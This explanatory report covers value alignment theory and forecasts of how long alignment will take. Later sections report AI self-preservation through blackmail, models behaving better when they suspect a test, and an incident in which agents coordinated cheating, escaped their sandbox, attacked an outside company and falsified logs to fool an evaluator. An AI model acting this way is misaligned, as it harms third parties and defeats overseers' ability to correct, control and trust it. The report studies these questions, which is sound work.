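# AGI that preserves human values: the research goal and why many expect it to take a long time

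## What it means for an AGI to preserve human values

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Some researchers think that building an AGI under which human values survive is a separate task from building an AGI, and that it may take decades longer. Others expect the extra work to take only years. They disagree partly about facts and partly because people use the same word for different goals, so it helps to define the goals before comparing the estimates.

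Capability means how well a system achieves its goals, whatever they are. This fits how computer scientists usually talk about intelligence. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, quote a well-known definition of it as the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which doesn't restrict the goals. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals or values its makers intend. A system could be highly capable without being aligned if, as Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence*, an agent of very high intelligence could have almost any final goal.

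This report uses "value-preserving AGI", which is not an established term, to mean an AGI under which human values continue to shape the future and can still develop. The definition concerns what happens in the world and leaves open how the AGI works internally. An AGI that itself holds human values could meet it. An AGI with hardly any values of its own might also meet it, if it does limited jobs safely and leaves the large decisions to people.

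### The names of the goal

Friendly AI is the oldest name for this goal still in use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), gave the idea its first book-length treatment in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He applied the term to AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and that benefit people and do not harm them. He also meant it to cover far more capable systems, so he ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is not very bright or believes something false. He compared the job to designing a bridge, where a cautious engineer plans for more and heavier trucks than anyone expects.

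Yudkowsky divided the work into content (getting a particular decision right), acquisition (building an AI that can learn what counts as right) and structure (building an AI that has learning this among its aims). He called arguments over content, the part people enjoy most, the icing on the cake. He thought acquisition was probably harder than structure in absolute terms, but anyone who builds a highly intelligent AI has to solve the general problem of learning anyway, so structure was the problem specific to Friendly AI.

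In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky made a specific proposal for which values an AGI should have, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the term "value loading" for the problem of getting the right values into the system in the first place. Some writers call this "goal loading" or "goal transfer".

"Alignment" has since replaced most of these terms. Gabriel and Ghazavi find the idea in a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. They cite the AI researcher Stuart Russell's 2019 use of "value alignment" for machines whose objectives match our own. They use the phrase broadly themselves, to cover both biased parole recommendations and the control of very advanced systems. They also point out that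 most technical work is about one person with one machine, while a society contains many people who disagree. The term's breadth makes it harder to say how long alignment will take, because "alignment" can refer to a chatbot that does what its user meant, whereas "Friendly AI" named an outcome for humanity.

### Getting values in, keeping them, letting them grow

An AGI that acts on its own over the long run must meet three requirements to preserve human values. It must acquire the right values (value loading). It must keep them as it learns, rewrites itself and builds successors (goal stability). And it must allow them to keep developing, which rules out lock-in, where a set of values or institutions becomes so firmly fixed that nobody can change it.

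*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) contains the stock example of failed value loading. Programmers train an AI to make humans smile, but it acquires a goal that tiny molecular smiley faces satisfy just as well, and once it has the power, it covers the solar system with them. The paper takes a less extreme example from the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect human life and prevent pain but give no weight to liberty, because their makers instilled only some human values.

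Self-improvement can cause a failure of stability. Suppose an AGI starts with a sound grasp of what its makers value, then improves itself by generating variants of its own code and keeping the ones that solve problems best. Nothing in that procedure selects for the original values, so after enough rounds the system is far more capable, but its goals are whatever the selected code happens to produce. Yudkowsky lists this kind of directed evolution among the ways to get a self-improving AI with no constant target. In 2001 he had already asked that Friendliness survive drastic changes in the AI's intelligence, its picture of the world and its philosophy, and even random hardware errors.

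Even if an AGI is loaded with human values accurately and keeps them stable, it could still lock in the moral mistakes of its time. If Americans of 1800 had built a superintelligence that permanently held the prevailing moral opinions of their day, it would still be protecting slavery. In a discussion of checking an AI's plans in advance, Yudkowsky says that the people of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Lock-in is older than computers. Gabriel and Ghazavi mention Baron Haussmann's rebuilding of Paris, whose open boulevards helped troops to move and made protest harder. A later government could rebuild those streets more easily than it could alter an AGI that protects its own goals.

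Stability and openness to change seem to conflict, and much of the early theory tries to achieve both. Yudkowsky recalls thinking that a self-modifying AI that maximizes a fixed utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is) will not let anyone tamper with that function. So he looked for a goal system that people could correct, and that would stay correctable as the AI modified itself. In this approach, the procedure for revising moral verdicts stays constant, but the verdicts can change.

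The procedure cannot accept every change in values, though. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material, describes a civilization whose members try to modify their own brains and, over a thousand years, accidentally reduce themselves to blissful idleness. Their values would have changed without any moral progress. The entry therefore suggests treating changes as valid when they come from learning facts, weighing more arguments or understanding oneself better.

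In 2004, Yudkowsky thought that keeping an abstract goal constant in a self-modifying system was relatively straightforward in theory, and that choosing something good for the AI to do was harder. He thought the hardest part was designing a framework in which pursuing the constant goal would not wipe out humanity by default, as pursuing the smiley-face goal would. These were one researcher's impressions of unsolved problems, so they are weak evidence about how long any of the problems would take to solve.

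### Grades of target

The least demanding alignment target is task-limited alignment, which means making an AGI do one bounded job safely without giving it the whole of human values. Yudkowsky's standard example is the strawberry task, in which an AI must place on a plate two strawberries that are identical down to the level of cells, though not of molecules, and then do nothing else. The AI has to be very capable, because copying a strawberry cell by cell takes technology well beyond anything humans have. If it makes strawberries and not something else, its makers have shown that they can direct it. Requiring it to stop afterward, without reshaping the world to protect the strawberries or make more of them, tests whether it stays within limits.

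Such an AI needs to grasp a few concepts and some restraints. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* addresses one part of the problem, which is conveying "give me a strawberry" so that a plastic strawberry does not count. The makers know well enough what they mean by a strawberry, so they don't need to define it philosophically, and at this stage they don't need to identify every component of human value. They must still rule out bad ways of getting strawberries, such as mugging people for them, so they have to build in some human values even here. This approach is also brittle because its safety depends on the operators choosing the right tasks.

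A more demanding target is an AGI that follows its operator's intent in whatever task the operator gives it. In Arbital's example, a friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator, you find only lemonade, and you bring the lemonade because your friend would have asked for it had they known. An AGI would have to do this reliably, even for much more unusual requests. A commenter on the forum post *a problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that an instruction-following AGI is easier to build than one with values of its own and more likely to be what developers try first.

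That may well be right, but an AGI of this grade by itself preserves only its operator's values. If the operator wants to impose the morals of 1800, a well-aligned assistant will help. Obedience also does not protect operators from their own dangerous requests. Yudkowsky imagines a genie that explains to its owner why his wish is dangerous, then grants it when he indignantly insists. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting the man.

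Full alignment with human values is the most demanding target. The AI acts on its own authority indefinitely, so whatever its makers left out or got wrong shapes the future unless the system has a way to find the mistake. This ranking is based on how much of human values the system must incorporate. Targets lower in the ranking can still be very hard, as the strawberry task is.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

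Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best-known attempt to specify what a fully aligned AGI would be aligned with. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means using a model of their mind to work out what an improved version of them would want.

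The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and better, and were closer to the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and gives public-spirited reasons. An AI that could read Fred's mind might find that the reasons are a cover for hatred, that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified at the plan. His extrapolated volition, meaning what he would want under these improved conditions, does not include killing Steve. The AI must also extrapolate people together, as if they had grown up in one another's company, because much of what makes people kinder is social.

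Yudkowsky gave rough measures of how extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much a person's wishes contradict each other. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept a conclusion at a short distance at once, but he would find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

The AI would extrapolate the volitions of all humans alive when it starts, giving the programmers no extra weight. Yudkowsky repeats in *What I Think, If Not Why* that the builders of a Friendly AI do not directly impress their personal values on it. One reason for including everyone equally is that the programmers may be as wrong as the people of 1800 were. Another is that outsiders have less cause to fight over who controls a project that extrapolates everyone. Animals and future people count only as far as living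 people, once extrapolated, would care about them. Bostrom observes that the choice of whom to include is a free parameter of the proposal. It is unclear what to do about embryos or people with severe dementia, and an AI that extrapolates only humans might treat animals and digital minds ungenerously.

Yudkowsky uses a simplified model to explain why a written list of good principles can't replace extrapolation. The model treats a person's values as a sum, U1 + U2 + U3 and so on, with one term for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. A list of ten commandments transfers at best ten rough copies, V1 to V10. The copies will not match the originals exactly, and an AI that follows the list will completely disregard everything from U11 onward. He adds that human psychology does not really run on utility functions, so even a full list would not fit. CEV instead points the AI at the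 human minds that the list came from.

People's extrapolated wishes will still conflict in places. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only where the wishes agree and leaves other matters open. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would, on reflection, want a superintelligence not to destroy them for raw materials, so the AI prevents that. People would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI leaves that choice to them. If the method finds no agreement on anything, even survival, it is probably faulty and its designers should rethink it.

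In the 2004 version, a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%, so agreement is not a majority vote. Blocking an action takes less agreement than steering the world toward a specific outcome, and this difference matters most for the wishes of our remote future selves. If they would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason to stop people from destroying it. If humanity's wishes as a whole are too chaotic, the young AI is supposed to stop and call a programmer, or shut down.

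Giving weight to intensity also carries a danger. In a 2023 note on the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which parties bargain and each has a chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99%, the expected value of failed bargaining is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. They would do better to hand over the entire future in exchange for being spared. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use a random choice of dictator as the starting point for bargaining, and that anyone who cannot reliably spot such a flaw is not fit to implement CEV. He says he may be unfit himself.

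Eliezer Yudkowsky never presented the details of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as final. While writing the 2004 paper, he demoted his own rules on coherence because they might make it too hard to correct the programmers' first attempt. He meant CEV only as an initial procedure, good enough to determine from humanity's extrapolated volition what should replace it. He also granted that different acceptable starting points might lead to different end points, each of them best by its own standard. This is awkward for a proposal meant to find out what humanity wants, but he accepted it as long as every end point was a good place to live.

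### Two dates

The AGI timeline is the expected date at which somebody builds AGI. The alignment timeline is the expected date at which researchers meet a stated alignment target. *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* defines t_g as the year in which AGI research is complete and t_f as the year in which research on friendliness is complete. A project that wants the eventual AI to be friendly needs friendliness research to finish first (t_f < t_g). The model also accounts for AGI research that leaks from such a project and helps others. The more friendliness research the project does each year, the more leakage it can tolerate.

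The model treats friendliness as a single quantity with one threshold. If there are several grades of target, each has its own t_f, and these may be far apart. Arbital's entry calls CEV far too challenging for anyone's first attempt at machine intelligence. CEV requires the AI to extrapolate humans, so the AI must be able to understand what people mean by "know more" or "extrapolate". That in turn requires a system that can learn goals from people at all. Getting all of this right the first time would be plausible only if CEV proves formally simpler than it looks and AGI is unusually far off. If AGI is 20 years away or less, the entry recommends building a task-limited AGI first and leaving CEV as something people can agree in advance to attempt afterwards.

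A forecaster could therefore consistently expect, to use illustrative numbers, task-limited alignment in 10 years, AGI in 20 and full alignment in 60. On this forecast, research on the limited target would finish in time for AGI, and research on the full target would finish about 40 years too late. Another forecaster who says that alignment will take 10 years may agree with the first on every point, or may mean that CEV itself is 10 years away.

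## Whether greater capability brings human values with it

If AI systems came to share human values simply by becoming more capable, value-preserving AGI would arrive at about the same time as AGI and require little separate research.

Greater capability could bring human values with it because any sufficiently intelligent mind ends up with good values, or because the training that makes an AI system capable also gives it human values. The theoretical arguments from 2008 to 2013 are mostly against the first possibility. The present disagreement is mostly about training.

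### Intelligence and final goals

The standard argument that intelligence does not determine an agent's values is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. One possible agent is a superintelligence whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

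Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hedonist who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thinks the preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning around it, and Bostrom's definition of intelligence covers only the planning.

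The orthogonality thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom says it does not depend on that view. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire might override them, or an agent might become very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

*The domain of orthogonality*, a forum post, argues that if moral truths motivate whoever understands them, a large part of Bostrom's graph is empty, because very intelligent agents would understand those truths and act on them. Bostrom's answer is that an agent could plan very well and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. This defends the thesis as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't tell us whether the systems people actually build will lack that faculty, and today's language models discuss moral questions fluently.

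*Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version of the thesis that is closer to engineering. It first claims that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as idealized mathematical agents and as physical ones. It then argues that if people can build human-level AIs at all, they can give them an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence people build directly or indirectly. If that is right, an AI's goals depend on its builders' choices and mistakes, and greater intelligence won't correct those mistakes.

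Still, human values are among the many goals that could be built into an AI. The orthogonality thesis supports the view that alignment will take a long time only when combined with the claim that human values are harder to build in than the alternatives. Bostrom makes a version of this claim, writing that an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. He notes separately that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. His comparison is plausible for a system whose goal a programmer writes by hand, but much less obvious for one that learns from human writing, where caring only about sand would be a strange thing to learn.

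### Why a capable agent would keep a wrong goal

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in a conference talk in March 2008 that a capable agent tends to keep its goal, even if the goal is wrong. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro says that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. It needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown, because it cannot play chess when it is off.

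The same reasoning applies to changes to the goal. Suppose someone proposes to make the robot prefer checkers. The robot evaluates the proposal using its current goal, sees that the change would lead to less chess, and so has a reason to prevent it. This reason doesn't depend on whether chess was a good goal, so an agent with a bad goal has as much reason to protect it as an agent with a good one.

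Bostrom generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them whatever they ultimately want. These include survival and what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals intact. He thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense more basic than survival for software, because a program can be copied or moved to another body, and its goal may not depend on which copy does the work. He also warns against reading these tendencies as urges, since people reliably file their tax returns to avoid trouble with their other plans without having a drive to file them.

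Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions, cases in which an agent would change its own goals. An agent might adopt a taste for revenge so that others believe its threats, an idea Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. It might delete part of its goals that takes up too much storage and will almost never matter. Bostrom adds that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. This last exception is important for alignment because it is the one designers could use. An AI whose goals include having its goals corrected has no reason to resist correction, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from a goal system that people could revise.

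Omohundro also has to show that an agent with goals will maximize a utility function. He argues that an agent that doesn't will waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in a circle and never be better off, and a self-improving AI will find and remove such faults in itself. This argument rules out inconsistent preferences, but it leaves many consistent ones that are very different from the chess robot's. An agent can be consistent while wanting only a modest amount of something, or while also caring about how it treats others in pursuing it.

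The danger from these incentives also depends on the agent's prospects. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that they are less threatening when an AI might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it, because a lower chance of winning also weakens the motive to fight. The AI has reason to fight only if its expected utility from aggression exceeds its expected utility from cooperating. As an illustration, suppose an AI values complete control at 100, a secure share under human rule at 30, and defeat at 0. It then gains from fighting only if its chance of winning is above 30%. If it is easily satisfied and values the share at 90, the chance has to be above 90%. A misaligned AI could cooperate for a long time on these terms, though the protection weakens as its capability grows.

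The argument about goal protection partly supports the optimists, because a capable AI has a reason to keep the right values if developers manage to instill them. So a lot depends on which values the system has when it becomes able to defend them. The next argument is about whether understanding human values could lead an AI to adopt them.

### Knowing what people mean without caring

A common objection to the worry that a highly capable AI could lack human values is that such a machine would understand what people meant and therefore do it. On this view, a machine that can't tell "maximize human pleasure" from "put everyone on a dopamine drip" would be too confused about the world to be dangerous. A widely read reply from 2013 points out that the objection assumes understanding a request gives a machine a motive to fulfill it. A superintelligence could predict in detail how horrified its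 makers would be by its plan, but if its goal gives no weight to their horror, the prediction won't give it a reason to change the plan.

The obvious fix is to tell the AI to do what people mean. The 2013 reply is that programmers would have to give this instruction to the seed, an early system that later improves itself into a superintelligence. The superintelligence would understand "do what we mean" perfectly, but the seed may not. The programmers would therefore have to spell it out using whatever signs of good behavior they can define, and the system would grow toward those signs, including any mistaken ones. They can't ask the superintelligence for help, because it doesn't exist yet and will help only if they have already got the instruction right.

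It's also unclear whether teaching a machine to understand meaning in general is easier than teaching it what people value. Understanding meaning may turn out to be thousands of separate problems with no common solution, and a system could have to understand values, among other things, before it can understand meaning in general.

The reply adds reasons why capability might come first. Intelligence is useful for almost any goal, so an AI with slightly defective goals will keep its intelligence but may lose its good intentions. Builders can score a program by whether it runs, but they have no comparable way to score whether answers to ethical dilemmas are becoming more correct. A system that is good at programming could also begin improving itself without being any good at moral philosophy.

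The argument has two parts, and either can be wrong even if the other is right. The first is that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. The second is that a system learns what people value too late for that knowledge to be used in shaping its goal. Language models are mainly relevant to the second part.

### How much a small mistake costs

The argument that an approximate copy of human values would not be good enough rests on two claims. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* defines complexity of value as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that even the shortest computer program that specifies them is long. Fragility of value is the claim that losing even a small part of the specification could lead to results most people would find unacceptable.

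Arbital's *Complexity of value* supports the claim that human values are complex with philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. The entry says that nobody could encode the list in one page of Python code. The list is long, and most of its items have no simple definition that separates the valuable forms from the worthless ones. The entry concedes that this argument can't be definitive until someone settles what would make a value judgment correct.

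In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that some single omissions from human values would destroy all value, though others would not. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing again and again. It finds the best single experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind keeps all the enjoyable feelings but not the idea that they should be about something real, so it feels it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. These examples illustrate the claim more than they prove it, since he says the full defense relies on about three-quarters of the posts he had written by then. His paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) concludes that Friendly AI is a solvable problem without a simple solution, and that a wise strategy would have the AI learn and inherit human values in detail.

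LessWrong compares the fragility of human values to dialing nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. The analogy assumes that nearly correct values, like a nearly correct phone number, are no better than wrong ones, which is the point in dispute.

Suppose an AI divides a budget of 30 among three goods that people value equally, and the best division is 10, 10, 10. The AI's objective leaves out the third good, so it chooses 15, 15, 0. If total value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts, the best division is worth 3√10, or about 9.49, and the AI's division is worth 2√15, or about 7.75, which is about 18% less. If total value is the product of the amounts, the best division is worth 1,000 and the AI's is worth 0.

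Whether values are fragile therefore depends on how they combine, not only on how complex they are. With ten equal goods instead of three, leaving one out removes only about 5% of the value under the square-root rule, so a longer list makes a single omission less harmful. Under the product rule, omitting one still removes all of it. Human values probably include both patterns. A future without chess would be only slightly worse, whereas novelty seems to multiply the value of other things, which is why Yudkowsky's example works.

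Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, represents scarcity, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of the attributes. Their first theorem says that if the robot's optimization converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level, as in the 15, 15, 0 division. They remark that this is unsurprising and that the outcome need not be bad.

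The second theorem gives the conditions for disaster. It requires that changing the world far enough in any direction eventually leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable (formally, that the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact for every u). Then, for any level of utility, optimizing the incomplete objective ends up at or below that level if the lowest possible value of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. This happens whichever attributes the person leaves out and whatever algorithm the robot uses.

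The floor makes a large difference. Suppose the budget is still 30, but an amount x of each good is worth 1 − e^(−x/10), and the third good is clean air, which can go below zero as pollution. The ideal division is worth about 1.90. If the floor is zero, the AI chooses 15, 15, 0 as before, which is worth about 1.55, again a loss of about 18%. If the floor is −30, the AI can run the air down to −30 and use what it gains to produce more of the other goods, giving 30, 30, −30, which is worth about −17.2. Lowering the floor further makes the result worse, without limit. Values that add up can therefore be fragile too, if the AI can push the neglected good low enough.

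Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started, and the same happens with every other pair of the four. A designer who watched only the early results would think the objective was good.

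They also show ways to avoid this. If the robot leaves the unmentioned attributes as they were, any gain on its objective is a real gain, although it's hard to stop a robot from affecting things nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can keep changing the objective so that it names whatever matters most at the moment. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided the robot doesn't waste resources, moves slowly compared with the person's reactions and lets the person make the changes. If the robot can waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of something unmentioned for a tiny gain, and the best guarantee is to switch it off at once. Combining frequent changes with protection of the unmentioned attributes leads to the best outcome.

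So the disaster in their model comes from a powerful optimizer pursuing a fixed objective without correction. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the result among works that discuss limiting optimization power to reduce the harm from bad objectives. Fragility and Omohundro's argument also reinforce each other here, because an agent that protects its goals prevents people from changing them. If an AI optimizes mildly, or gives some weight to what people want alongside its own goals, small errors in its values need not be ruinous. The paperclip maximizer may make the problem look worse than it is, because its goal is far from human values rather than slightly off. A better test would be an AI that tries to be honest and helpful but has a slightly odd idea of both. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimize before it did something terrible.

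### The case that language models already carry human values

In the older arguments, programmers write a goal by hand. But developers of language models train a network to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Nobody has to list what people value, because the writing is full of boredom, friendship and freedom, and of arguments about when each of them matters, and a network has to learn about these things to predict the writing well.

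Matthew Barnett made the best-known version of this argument in 2023, in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*. He noted that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could judge how good or bad a described situation was about as sensibly as an ordinary person. He claimed that earlier writers had expected it to be hard to give a machine a usable specification of human values, and that developers now had something close to one, well before superintelligence. He did not claim that those writers had expected a superintelligence to fail to understand human values.

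Language models could explain why the dopamine drip is a bad way to make people happy years before any of them could carry out long projects alone. The 2013 argument assumed the reverse order, in which programmers had to define good behavior for a seed AI that could not yet understand them. Because the understanding came first, builders can use it while the system is still weak enough to correct.

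In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that human values can't be very complicated, because nearly everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. Science can be more complicated because no single person has to know all of it. They therefore expected an AI to learn values before it has any dangerous abilities, and they thought a system that already had good values would help to keep them as it became more capable. They also argued that developers have far more control over an AI than parents have over a child. Developers can see and change every number in the network, and training adjusts those numbers directly, whereas a parent can only talk, reward and punish.

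On this view, the orthogonality thesis is true but mostly irrelevant. A superintelligence whose only goal is to count grains of sand may be possible, but developers do not draw minds at random from Bostrom's graph of possible minds. They start from human writing, reward humanlike good conduct, and can repeat the process thousands of times before a system is powerful. The high Kolmogorov complexity of human values is no great obstacle either, because a large network already stores many things that no one could write out in a page of code, such as how to tell a sincere apology from a sarcastic one.

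The reply is that all this shows understanding, which is consistent with the 2013 argument. Human writing teaches a network about cruelty and fraud as thoroughly as kindness. A model that can write a convincing swindler has learned how swindlers think, so something besides the writing has to determine which of these patterns the model acts on. Developers rely on further training for that, but this training rewards what a model says and does and can't directly reward its reasons. A model that cares about the user and one that produces whatever its raters approve of will give the same answers as long as raters can recognize a good one, but will give different answers when the plan that sounds best isn't the one that works.

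Using a model's moral judgment as the specification has a similar weakness. A second system that optimizes hard for a high rating from the model will look for outcomes the model overrates. This is the smiley-face problem with a much better judge, and no one yet knows how much better the judge has to be to prevent it.

Defenders of the optimistic view have a fair answer. We can't inspect other people's motives either. We trust a friend because she has behaved well in many situations, including some where behaving badly would have paid. If a model does the same across millions of conversations, it becomes a strained hypothesis that it has merely learned to please. They can also question whether a network keeps its motives somewhere apart from its dispositions to act, since training shapes those dispositions directly. Both sides should then be interested in cases where doing the right thing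 costs a model something it was pursuing. (Whether good behavior survives later training is a question about goal stability, and is separate from this one.)

### Models that recognize a wrong and commit it

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published such a test in June 2025 under the title *Agentic Misalignment*. Its researchers gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. In the main scenario, a model reads that an executive plans to replace it later that day and finds emails showing that the executive is having an affair. The researchers didn't ask for or suggest blackmail, but they arranged the story so that it was the easiest way to prevent the replacement.

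Most of the models resorted to blackmail at least some of the time. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Several models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical or very risky, then decided that the circumstances justified it and sent the message. When the researchers varied the story, they found that either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction could be enough to produce harmful behavior. With neither, the behavior almost disappeared. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the rates, but not to zero.

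People who distinguish knowing human values from caring about them can cite this result as very direct evidence, because the models knew and stated the relevant moral considerations but acted against them. The result also fits Omohundro's prediction, since the models acted to avoid replacement and to protect a goal.

The other side can object that the test was contrived. The story closed off better options and put the damaging emails where the model was bound to find them, as a thriller would, and a network trained on fiction may have continued the plot. Anthropic reported that it knew of no such behavior in real use at the time. One of its measurements is some evidence against the fiction explanation, however. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in about 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it stated that it was in a test. If it had been continuing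 an obvious story, one would expect the opposite pattern, though its statements may not reflect what it was responding to.

Another reading of the result poses some difficulty for both sides. People also use blackmail to save their positions, so the models behaved like people with bad priorities rather than like agents that care only about counting sand. This suggests that human writing does pass on human motives, including the bad ones.

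Developers then reduced the behavior quickly. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, four months after Claude Opus 4. According to its system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model, the rate of misconduct in these scenarios was close to zero. Optimists can reasonably say that a few months of ordinary work fixed a failure that some took for a deep problem.

However, the same system card reports that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated tester. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal patterns that the model uses to recognize artificial situations, some of the misconduct came back, though at lower rates than in the earlier models. So the improvement depended partly on the model recognizing tests. As models get better at recognizing tests, good scores become a less reliable guide to how they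 will act elsewhere.

Evidence also came from an incident in July 2026 that was not staged. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks, some of which were by mistake impossible to solve legitimately. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated and reported in August that the agents had set up an unauthorized message board and used it to coordinate cheating. Hundreds of them broke out of the test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents also falsified records of their actions because they believed an automated evaluator would read the records and reject solutions obtained with their methods.

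Those agents could predict what the evaluator would object to, and they used that ability to hide it. Their behavior is an example of what the 2013 argument described, in systems far more capable than the GPT-4 that Barnett wrote about. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the investigation, said in an interview that many of the actions were not narrowly connected to cheating. For instance, the agents worked to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group in general, as instrumental convergence predicts. Some agents gave up their own working environments to pass information to others. This agrees with Bostrom's point that software may prioritize its goal over the survival of any particular copy of itself, though one might have expected each program to fight for its own survival.

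People who expect an easier path can point out that the agents had an ordinary goal, which was to pass the test they had been given. Training that rewards passing could plausibly produce agents that pass by any means available. If so, the fault lies in the scoring, and developers can fix that just as they reduced the blackmail. Their opponents would answer that developers have only scores to train on, and that a more capable system finds more ways to earn a high one. The two sides still disagree about how much work it takes to close the gap between what earns a high score and what developers want, and whether developers must repeat that work each time the systems improve.

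## The case that the research must be done in sequence and takes decades

The main argument that alignment will take decades is that it needs a lot of serial time, more than capability research does. Serial time is the calendar time needed to complete a chain of steps in which each depends on the result of the one before, however many people work on it. Hiring more people speeds up work that divides into independent pieces, but it helps much less with such a chain.

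The philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gives several reasons why it matters when people work on threats to humanity's survival. One is serial depth. If the work requires a long chain of steps, each done after the last, that favors starting early. Ord also discusses nearsightedness, the difficulty of telling which work will matter when a problem is still far off, which favors waiting.

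### Growth and the two kinds of AI

In 2013, Yudkowsky asked whether slower economic growth might be good news. He had grown up thinking of growth as a large part of what makes life better, and he still thought it would be if technology progressed steadily. But he expected the future to depend on whether researchers finished Friendly AI before somebody built an unfriendly one, and he suspected that growth made the unfriendly one more likely to come first.

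Friendly AI seemed to him more mathematical than unfriendly AI and more dependent on insights that build on one another. An unfriendly AI can be any design that works, so its builders can combine many parts that separate teams develop at the same time. He also thought its builders gain more from raw computing power. A richer world has more researchers and computers, which speeds up both projects, but speeds up unfriendly AI more.

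Suppose an unfriendly AGI takes 10,000 person-years of work that can be done in parallel, and Friendly AI takes 20 years of steps that must be done in order. With 250 people working on AGI, it arrives in 40 years, and Friendly AI is ready 20 years earlier. If growth quadruples the number of researchers in both fields, AGI arrives in 10 years, but Friendly AI still takes 20.

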